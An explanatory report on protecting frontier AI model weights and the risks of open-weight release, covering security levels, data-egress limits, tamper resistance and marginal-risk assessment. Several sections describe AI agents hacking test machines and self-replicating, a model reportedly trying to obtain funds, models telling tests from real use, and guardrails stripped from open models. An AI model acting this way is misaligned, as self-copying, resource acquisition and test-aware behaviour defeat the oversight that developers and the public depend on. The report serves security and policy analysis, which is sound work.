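*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, examines how a company could protect its weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. It estimates which attackers could use each method and sets out five security levels (SL), each defined by the attackers it should stop.

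| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

The step from SL3 to SL4 is large. RAND's experts thought eight of the 38 methods were probably beyond the three weakest groups of attackers but within reach of states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5 attacker to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation.

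According to RAND, a thief with the weights and computing power needs only the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) to run the model. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because it is a small amount of information that many employees need to know, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

RAND counts one, arguably two, leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Successful thefts are much harder to count, because a state would probably keep a stolen model to itself rather than reveal the theft by publishing the model on BitTorrent. Security officials told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

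### What levels have developers reached?

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced security measures that it said protect its weights against attackers other than states. They include limiting outgoing data and requiring two people to authorise certain actions. Anthropic's policy at the time, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, covered criminal groups, corporate espionage teams, its own employees and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. This coverage is close to SL3, but with weaker protection against insiders.

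The same article argues that Anthropic was probably falling short even of this, because it keeps its weights on cloud companies' machines. Its security can therefore be no better than theirs, and a cloud company's own espionage team could probably get in. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied to the article. The argument depends on whether the hardware can hide the weights from the company that operates it. Thiergart and colleagues give the critics some support, having found that the security of commercial AI chips generally isn't designed to stop someone with physical access.

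Another critical article, *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, objects that Anthropic exempted some insiders with access to the systems that process weights. Outsiders can often hack an insider's account, so a company that can't protect its weights from insiders can't protect them from many outsiders either.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside analysis from 2026, puts the leading AI companies broadly at SL3, which is not enough to stop a state attacker. Such estimates are rough because companies keep the details of their defences secret. Anthropic, for example, withholds parts of its security plans from the public to avoid helping attackers.

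Anthropic says in the October 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it cannot guarantee a specific level of protection against future attackers. Its goals for July 2027 include a broad programme of security improvements.

Attackers are also improving, partly because they can use AI. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name, identifies cyber capability as the main cause of changes in the company's report, including those to the appendix on weight security.

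According to Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's February 2026 policy includes SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. An industry recommendation is weaker than a company's own commitment, but strict security slows research, so a company that adopts it alone may fall behind less careful rivals. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* makes the same argument about SL5, and considers SL3 appropriate for current models because it should stop criminals from stealing the weights and spreading them widely. SL3 is therefore more useful for keeping a model off the open internet than for keeping it from a rival government.

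SL5 is years away. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for this group, which has started with buildings and chips because companies have to plan for them years ahead.

### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can't simply disconnect the servers that hold a model's weights, because the model's answers have to reach users. But an answer is tiny compared with the weights. At about four bytes per token, a 500-token answer is 2 kilobytes, and Kimi K3's files are nearly 800 million times as large.

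Thiergart and colleagues propose to use this difference by keeping the weights in isolated groups of machines, where hardware limits how much data can leave. The limit would hold even if an intruder had taken over the software and nobody had noticed. The time it takes to steal a model is then

time = size of the copy ÷ permitted rate

Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, so nobody needs to steal it, but its published size is useful for estimating how long a theft of model weights would take. Transferring its 1.56 TB (12,480 gigabits) takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, the speed of a fast home connection. At one gigabyte per day, it takes 1,560 days, or over four years, and the model would be badly outdated by the end.

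Compression and smaller models shorten these times:

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 gigabyte per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 as published | 1,560 GB | 3.5 hours | 4.3 years |
| Kimi K3, "2-bit" version | 861 GB | 1.9 hours | 2.4 years |
| Kimi K3, "1-bit" version | 594 GB | 1.3 hours | 1.6 years |
| A model with 27 billion parameters at 4 bits | 15 GB | 2 minutes | 15 days |

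The compressed versions of Kimi K3 are less accurate, and the thief would have to compress the model before sending it out. That would be difficult under the draft standard, which allows only tested and signed code to run next to the weights. A small model doesn't need to be compressed first, and a limit of one gigabyte per day would protect it for only about two weeks.

A thief may not need to copy the whole model from one site. A mixture-of-experts model may still work, though less well, without the experts it rarely uses. If a company made its model by lightly retraining a published one, a thief can download the original and steal only the changes. If four sites each hold the full model and each separately limits how fast data can leave, a thief who has broken into all four can take a quarter from each and finish in a quarter of the time.

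The biggest practical difficulty is legitimate traffic. A machine running Kimi K3 at its shared ceiling of 3,500 tokens per second would produce about 300 million tokens a day, or 1.2 GB of text, so a single machine could use up the whole daily allowance. The 80 machines needed to serve 5,000 simultaneous users would produce about 97 GB a day. A limit high enough to allow that would let a thief copy out all of Kimi K3's weights in 16 days, but only by displacing every customer's answers, which people would notice. Using a tenth of the traffic would be less conspicuous but would take more than five months.

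Strict limits therefore suit a model that a company uses for its own research better than one it sells to millions of people. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the developer's servers. They suggest keeping more of the work on those servers, for instance by sending out only the model's final answer and not its reasoning.

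A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying model weights out on a 2 TB drive. The draft standard would require people to work in pairs in the most sensitive areas, and would allow larger transfers only on encrypted drives.

In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into physical security. It had also built a system to check that outputs come from a particular set of weights, which could make it harder to smuggle out pieces of a model disguised as ordinary answers.

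### Can a model copy itself?

A model on a developer's servers normally can't read its own weights. The scaffolding runs the model's commands on other machines, such as a sandbox, which don't need to hold the weights. To copy itself, the model would have to break into the servers that do hold them, and would face the same limits and checks as a human thief. Thiergart and colleagues consider this a form of insider threat. They expect defences against states to largely work against models too, but their draft includes none specific to models.

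RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the skills a model would need to obtain weights and computing power, install a copy of itself and keep it running. Some tasks require the model to pass a financial service's identity checks, and others require it to buy computing power from a cloud company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

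These were simplified tasks in controlled settings. In the real world, a model would have to complete several of them in a row without being noticed. If it had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep access to the machine. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in practice, or that it would try without being told to. AISI had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts.

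In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research reported a test that combined several of the steps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), agents broke into vulnerable computers on a test network and set up a working copy of a model there, with scaffolding. A successful copy could then attack the next computer. The researchers believe this is probably the first demonstration of an AI model copying itself by exploiting security flaws, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026).

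| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Qwen | 6–19% |

The 81% figure is for Claude Opus 4.6 copying the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model. Claude had no access to its own weights. The result shows that it was good at breaking into the test machines and installing a model on them, but provides no evidence that it could get its own weights out of Anthropic. Only the Qwen models copied Qwen onto another machine without help from a different model.

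The test machines were also easy targets. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such environments to "soft jelly". He considered the research valuable but expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. The easy targets are less of a reason to discount the models' rate of improvement. In the previous generation, Claude Opus 4 succeeded 6% of the time and GPT-5 never did.

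### What a copied model would still need

To run, a copied model would still need hardware, money to pay for it or a way to take it over, and some means of staying hidden.

For a model the size of Kimi K3, this is a serious obstacle. At the $40 an hour assumed earlier for an eight-GPU machine, running a single copy would cost about $350,000 a year. Cloud companies check customers' identities and cut off those who don't pay. If the model took over someone else's GPUs instead, the owners would probably notice that expensive machines they needed were busy. Moving the files would take about 35 hours at 100 megabits per second. A cheaper machine could run the model from its internal drive, but each answer would take 20 minutes or more, so any hacking would be very slow.

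Lack of money may be a weaker barrier than it first appears, since models did relatively well on RepliBench's tests of obtaining it. A model in Anthropic's tests may also have tried to get money. In a follow-up letter about the company's three breaches, the office of US Representative Casar asked how an Anthropic model had attempted to obtain funds and how close it came to succeeding, and complained that Anthropic had not fully answered.

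All three parts of the argument are weaker for a small model. At 15 GB, Qwen3.6-27B would cross the same 100-megabit connection in 20 minutes, and it could run on a gaming computer whose owner rarely checks what the machine is doing. In the Palisade test, it needed only one datacentre GPU to match GPT-5.4's success rate. The scans for open Ollama servers also found many poorly guarded machines that can run a small model, and running a copy on a hijacked machine requires no money for rent.

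Small models have disadvantages too. Even 15 GB is far larger than an ordinary computer virus, and a graphics card running at full load is noisy and hot, so a copy could be noticed. Models that fit on one card have also trailed the best models by months, so defenders can search for them with more capable ones. Anyone can already download a small open-weight model, so copying it gives no one new access. The added danger is that copies could keep spreading without a person starting each one, and no single operator could stop them all.

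According to a September 2025 study described in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the ability to self-replicate is not enough to make an AI agent dangerous, and its autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools and networks matter far more. The Hugging Face attack supports this, since the agents did their damage without any known copying of weights.

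But the attack also suggests that a persistent agent could copy itself because a second copy would help it finish its task, even without any desire to survive.

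## What changes once anyone can download the weights?

Developers can try to limit the spread of stolen or leaked weights, but they deliberately give up this control when they publish a model's weights, in return for real benefits. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, identify five ways open-weight models differ from hosted ones: more people can get them, users can customise them more freely and run them on their own hardware, and developers can neither withdraw them nor monitor their use.

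### The five properties

More people can get the model because nobody has to approve a download. A developer can reserve the weights for certain users, such as adults or researchers, but it can't easily check who they are or stop them from sharing copies, as Meta found with LLaMA. Hardware and skill still limit who can run a large model.

Open-weight models are easier to customise because users have the weights and can see every intermediate value the model computes. They can compress the model, remove parts of it or fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but they decide which methods to allow and what to charge. People with their own copy can train it however they like, for example to write in a language the developer neglected or to stop refusing requests.

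Users who download the weights have the whole model, so they can run it locally. A hospital can run it on its own computers and fine-tune it on patient records without sending those records to another company.

The developer can't withdraw the model because it doesn't control the copies. It can ask the sites that distribute the weights to stop, but people who already have them can keep using them and share them directly with others.

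Finally, the developer can't monitor use because the prompts don't pass through its servers. Kapoor and colleagues think a developer could arrange some monitoring with companies that host open-weight models for customers, since those companies know which models they are running. The developer normally can't see any use on a private machine or a rented server.

The developer's inability to interfere with a downloaded model creates risks, but it also benefits some researchers. Kapoor and colleagues mention research that simulates human behaviour, including toxic speech. The researchers needed a model without safety filters because most hosted models would suppress that speech. Scientists also need a model to stay the same so that others can repeat their experiments, but companies regularly retire hosted models.

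### Repairing a flaw after release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show what a developer loses when it publishes weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outsiders then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version, and its customers got the safer model without doing anything.

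The other model is gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month, which is about 100,000 a day. At that rate, if OpenAI took a week to discover a flaw like GPT-4o's in this model, it would already have been downloaded about 700,000 times. The number of users would be smaller, because one person or automated system can download the same file many times.

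OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask Hugging Face to remove the old one. But it can't change the copies people already have, and it doesn't know who has them. Some users would never hear about the problem, and others would put off switching because they had already tested their products with the old weights. Anyone who had fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat the work on the new one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that a flaw in a popular model can cause the same failure in many products at once, and that a correction works only where people choose to adopt it.

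Releasing the weights can also make a model easier to repair. Outside researchers can examine the weights directly, so they may find a flaw sooner, and users can fix their own copies without waiting for the developer. These benefits could justify releasing the weights when the flaw is an ordinary defect, since most users want a model that works, but not when it is a dangerous ability, because the people most likely to misuse that ability are the least likely to install the fix.

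### Safeguards around the model

Casper and colleagues separate the safeguards that operate outside a model from those that developers train into it. The main external safeguards are classifiers that screen prompts and answers, and someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get them. Developers can publish classifiers too, as the French company Mistral did with Shieldstral, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If the brewery put a chatbot on its website, it would have good reason to install a classifier, but a person who wants harmful answers can leave the classifier out, which takes no skill.

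Hosted models appear to rely heavily on this kind of safeguard. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of safe and risky cybersecurity tasks, recorded 5,614 refusals by hosted models. In 5,586 of these (99.5%), the provider's system blocked the request or switched to another model. The model itself refused in the other 28.

The models might have refused more often without the filters, because a filter can stop a request before the model can respond. For GPT-6 Astra, 863 of 865 refusals were immediate. Claude Opus 4.8, however, used about 247,000 tokens on average before Anthropic's filter stopped it, so it was evidently working on the tasks.

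### Safeguards in the weights

Refusals that a developer has trained into a model come with every copy, but anyone with a copy can train or edit them out.

In May 2026 the *Financial Times* and Alice, an AI safety group, tested models that people had altered in this way. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Irish Times' reprint of the *Financial Times* article, reports that the newspaper removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using a freely available tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about spreading a poisonous gas indoors and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

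The test is good evidence that refusals are easy to remove, but weaker evidence of danger, because the article doesn't show whether the answers were correct or hard to find elsewhere.

Only one person needs to remove a model's refusals, because others can download the result. The tool's creator told the *Financial Times* that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded a total of 13 million times. These are his own figures, but Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Google described the problem as a known technical challenge for all open models, and Meta declined to comment.

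Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning on ordinary data can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. For example, the brewery might fine-tune a model on old customer emails to teach it the company's style, and end up with a chatbot that tells customers how to do something dangerous. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), standard tests often miss this kind of change.

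Some published models have few refusals to remove. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the non-profit SaferAI tested it on offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web, which cites TechCrunch's report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. If the pattern in *CyberDualEval* holds here, many of those refusals came from Anthropic's filters, and the two models' weights may differ less than the results suggest.

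The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It rated the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Like SaferAI, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks. It also found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models' safeguards did. This result is milder than SaferAI's, which may be because the two evaluations used different questions.

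CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to jailbreak, and harder for outsiders to hijack when it runs as an agent, than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. This helps a business that lets strangers send prompts to its own copy, but it does little to stop misuse by whoever has the copy, because they can change the weights instead of using a jailbreak.

Hosted models are also far from secure. According to The Next Web, the non-profit FAR.AI tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. But Google and xAI can block a jailbreak for every user once they know about it.

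### Can safeguards in the weights be made to last?

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard in the weights survives attempts to remove it by further training or editing. Researchers often measure it in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and the training software adjusts the weights slightly.

Most safeguards fail within a few hundred steps of further training, probably because developers add them late. A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns from large amounts of text. Later training can teach it not to use some of that knowledge, but most of the knowledge stays in the weights, and a little more training can make the model use it again.

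In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start by filtering its training data. Their software first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which caught about 8% of the documents. A classifier could then restore the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. The two-stage filter added less than 1% to training computation.

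The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text, including one on unfiltered data for comparison. To measure the effect of filtering without handling dangerous information, they used questions about related but harmless biology.

A model that always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46% on the original multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model can't compare the answers. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they did not do noticeably worse on subjects other than biology.

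Next, the team attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text it had filtered out. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, over ten times as many as earlier safeguards could withstand. The main alternative was circuit breaking, a method that developers use after pretraining to scramble a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The two methods have different weaknesses:

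| What the attacker does | Circuit breaking | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the model on harmless text | Quickly stops working | Still works |
| Fine-tunes the model on the filtered-out biology | Fails much sooner | Resists for up to 10,000 steps |
| Gives the model a passage containing the answer | Still works | Fails |
| Fine-tunes the model and gives it the passage | Fails | Fails |

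Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack, but the combination also failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt, for instance from a web search. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document gains little from having a model read it to them. Filtering might even help here, because experts search for technical information better than novices do, and a model that knows nothing about a subject may search badly. Casper and colleagues note that nobody has tested this directly in large models.

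Ten thousand training steps are also fairly quick and cheap to run. The attack took about 17 hours on two datacentre GPUs, which would cost around $170 at $5 per GPU per hour, the rate assumed earlier for Kimi K3's machine. Suitable training text may be harder to get. The biology texts and test questions the team used cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that putting together genuinely dangerous material would take more expertise. This could stop an amateur, but a government could afford it, and anyone who succeeded could give the retrained model to others.

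Filtering training data seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. A model has to read particular documents to learn a laboratory technique, but it can learn to be rude or to comply with a harmful request from almost any kind of text. In earlier studies, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Filtering is also difficult in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. Removing all of it would make a model safer but worse at finding and repairing flaws.

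The experiment's models were also small and hadn't been trained as chatbots or agents. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and larger models may learn more from whatever the filter misses.

Later work by Casper and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, found that inventors of tamper-resistant training methods often report resistance to thousands of examples, but even the best methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Developers add these safeguards after pretraining, but the finding is still a reason for caution about the 10,000-step result, which comes from the team that built the filter.

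OpenAI also found one version of data filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. It is hard to say why it failed when O'Brien and colleagues' filter succeeded, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they removed it. Casper and colleagues think that someone with enough data and training can undo the safeguards in any model. If so, developers can only hope to make this require enough data and training to deter most people.

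### Options between hosting and publishing

A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterward, so it has good reason to host a new model first and decide later whether to release the weights.

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent the time evaluating the model's safety with vetted security partners. It then published the weights under a permissive licence. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to stay registered while they use the models most capable of such attacks.

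A two-week delay before publication is enough time to test a model and repair some of the flaws it finds in important software. But many organisations take longer than that to install repairs, and attackers get the model once the delay ends. A delay protects people better if the developer is willing to extend it, or cancel publication, when the tests go badly.

A developer can also let customers fine-tune a model while hosting it, and see what they try to change. The developer will probably learn more about ordinary customers than about criminals, who can avoid being watched by waiting for the weights to be released.

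A developer can also publish only part of the model. The user's computer runs some of the layers and the developer's server runs the others, so the developer can still cut off access. For a language model, the two machines have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if there are only a few. Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how large the hidden part would have to be to prevent this.

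In principle, a developer could instead publish the whole model in encrypted form and require users to send the developer each prompt for encryption. But current methods only work for models with tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

A developer can also give the full weights to a small group of vetted recipients. This lets security researchers and universities do work they couldn't do through an API, but it depends on every recipient keeping the file safe. Meta shared LLaMA with approved researchers, and the weights leaked. Sharing weights this way makes most sense shortly before publication, when a leak would only give outsiders the model a few days early. If the developer never intends to publish, a leak can do as much damage as publication.

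The simplest compromise, which many companies already make, is to keep their best model on their own servers and publish a smaller or older one. But the published model may not be much weaker at the things that matter. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's leading hosted model at the time, on a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons.

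Developers should therefore test a model's dangerous abilities separately, after trying to remove its safeguards, because some users will try to remove them too. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, using fine-tuning, before releasing it. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test.

Özcan and colleagues propose several levels of openness and would require this kind of evidence before publication. A developer could move to a more open level only with credible evidence that it can control the risks. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend stricter limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer can't add protection after release. Z.ai helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, but The Next Web reports that the company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

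Critics could reply that no model would ever qualify. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A rule that demanded proof of safety would in practice ban the publication of capable models, and the research and privacy they make possible would be lost. A more workable rule would depend on whether a determined group of testers, with full access to the weights and a realistic budget, could get seriously harmful help from the model. The testers might still miss something, but they would be testing the same model that attackers will have.

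Such a rule would also have to apply to more than one company. Özcan and colleagues point out that one developer can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, so a company that withholds a model for safety achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable one the next month.

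## How much risk does publishing the weights add?

Publishing a model does the most damage when it lets people do something harmful that they couldn't do before. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to that from existing models and other tools. A model that can explain how a virus infects cells adds almost no risk by doing so if Wikipedia explains it too. A model that only matches the best one people could already download also adds little, even if both are dangerous.

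Publishing a model's weights may add a lot of risk compared with one alternative and hardly any compared with another. Kapoor and colleagues suggest comparing open-weight models with older technology, such as web search, or with hosted models. A developer can also compare publishing a model with offering the same model only through an API.

### Six steps for assessing a threat

Kapoor and colleagues adapted a method from computer security into six steps, and tried it on the use of AI to search software for flaws. Their analysis dates from February 2024:

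| Step | Automated search for software flaws |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws they can exploit |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, and one flaw is enough for them, while defenders have to deal with every flaw |
| Existing defences | Defenders can run the same tools first, protect systems in several layers and pay outsiders who report flaws |
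| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of criminals succeeding at this with an open-weight model; providers of hosted models can't easily tell a criminal's search from a defender's |
| Ease of defending | Models help defenders too, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep getting the best tools and use them, and better models don't shift the balance sharply towards attackers |

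They concluded that the marginal risk was low. By 2026, however, government testers had found open-weight models that could carry out long stretches of a simulated cyberattack on their own. The fourth step therefore needs a new answer, and the assumptions in the last step look less reliable.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people and reached the opposite conclusion, judging the marginal risk considerable and the defences poor. Image-editing software could already produce these images, but once someone has fine-tuned an open-weight image model on photographs of a particular person, people with no skill can make them too. Many of these models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading.

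Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked left out some of the steps or covered them only in part. This helps explain why researchers disagreed so much. One group could show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, another could reply that the information is online anyway, and both could be right.

The method's inventors acknowledge that it can't determine whether a developer should publish the weights, because it doesn't compare the risk with the benefits, and that it can't cover threats nobody has thought of.

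### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker who had technical experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they removed the model's refusals almost completely and tried to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

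The training substantially improved the model's results in biology, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. It still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on every internal biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a competing open-weight model. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

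In hacking, the extra training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, and it mostly failed because of things like managing its time badly or giving up too early. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

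OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the company's "High" level of capability, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI published the weights after also finding that another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests.

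Comparing gpt-oss with o3 can understate the risk of publishing the weights. OpenAI could monitor o3's users and withdraw the model, so a downloadable model with the same scores would be more dangerous. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what a skilled attacker might get from the hosted model with jailbreaks. This assumes that o3's safeguards would fail completely. If they stop some attackers, publishing gpt-oss added more risk than the difference in scores indicates.

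The comparison with other open-weight models has the opposite bias. Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same harmful training, so the comparison underestimates what an attacker could already do with them.

A test before release also can't establish how much harm a model will eventually do, because users continue to fine-tune it and connect it to better tools. Tse and colleagues add that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes safety tests harder to trust. They want developers to repeat the comparison when something important changes, and to test most thoroughly when an open-weight model would overtake the best hosted ones.

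### When each release becomes the next baseline

OpenAI's team warned that its own method could fail to catch a series of open-weight releases that reaches a dangerous level in small steps. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues, contains the same objection.

Suppose each new model carries 5% more risk than the one before. A developer could truthfully describe every release as a minor change, but after 20 releases the risk would be more than two and a half times what it was at the start. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" problem and credits the idea to Alaga and Chen. Companies make it worse by choosing different baselines. Some compare a new model with their own previous one and others with a competitor's, so two rivals can each justify their next release by pointing to the other's last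 one.

Because an open-weight release is permanent, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that developers never justify such a release only by comparing it with earlier ones.

One reply is that the baseline can stay fixed. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with situations other than the present one, including hypothetical ones. An analyst could keep comparing new models with what people could do using only a search engine in, say, 2022. The 5% increases would then add up to a growing total. The fifth step of their framework also accounts for better defences, which can reduce the total even as models improve.

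A comparison with the latest models can still answer a narrower question: what would one company achieve by holding back? It would achieve very little if thousands of people already had an equally capable model on their disks. But that wouldn't make the situation safe or show that the earlier release was a good idea. The objection therefore rules out using the latest release as the only baseline, but it doesn't refute the concept of marginal risk. A developer needs to know both how much risk its model adds and how large the total risk has become, as OpenAI's team also concluded.

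### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models, so defenders have little time to prepare for each new ability before anyone can download it.

Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

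"Not clearly better" is a lenient standard. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, which also suggests that four months is a low estimate.

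Epoch AI gives two more reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers optimize more aggressively for public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, so outsiders may not be able to test the best model that exists.

For cyberattacks, the most detailed comparison is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that someone with a general technical background could solve to ones for people with ten years' experience in security. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best hosted models of February, four months earlier.

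AISI also used longer tests in simulated networks. In one, The Last Ones, the model has to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind and because a model can get stuck for reasons unrelated to hacking.

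Together, the results put open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, a long attempt at one of the simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

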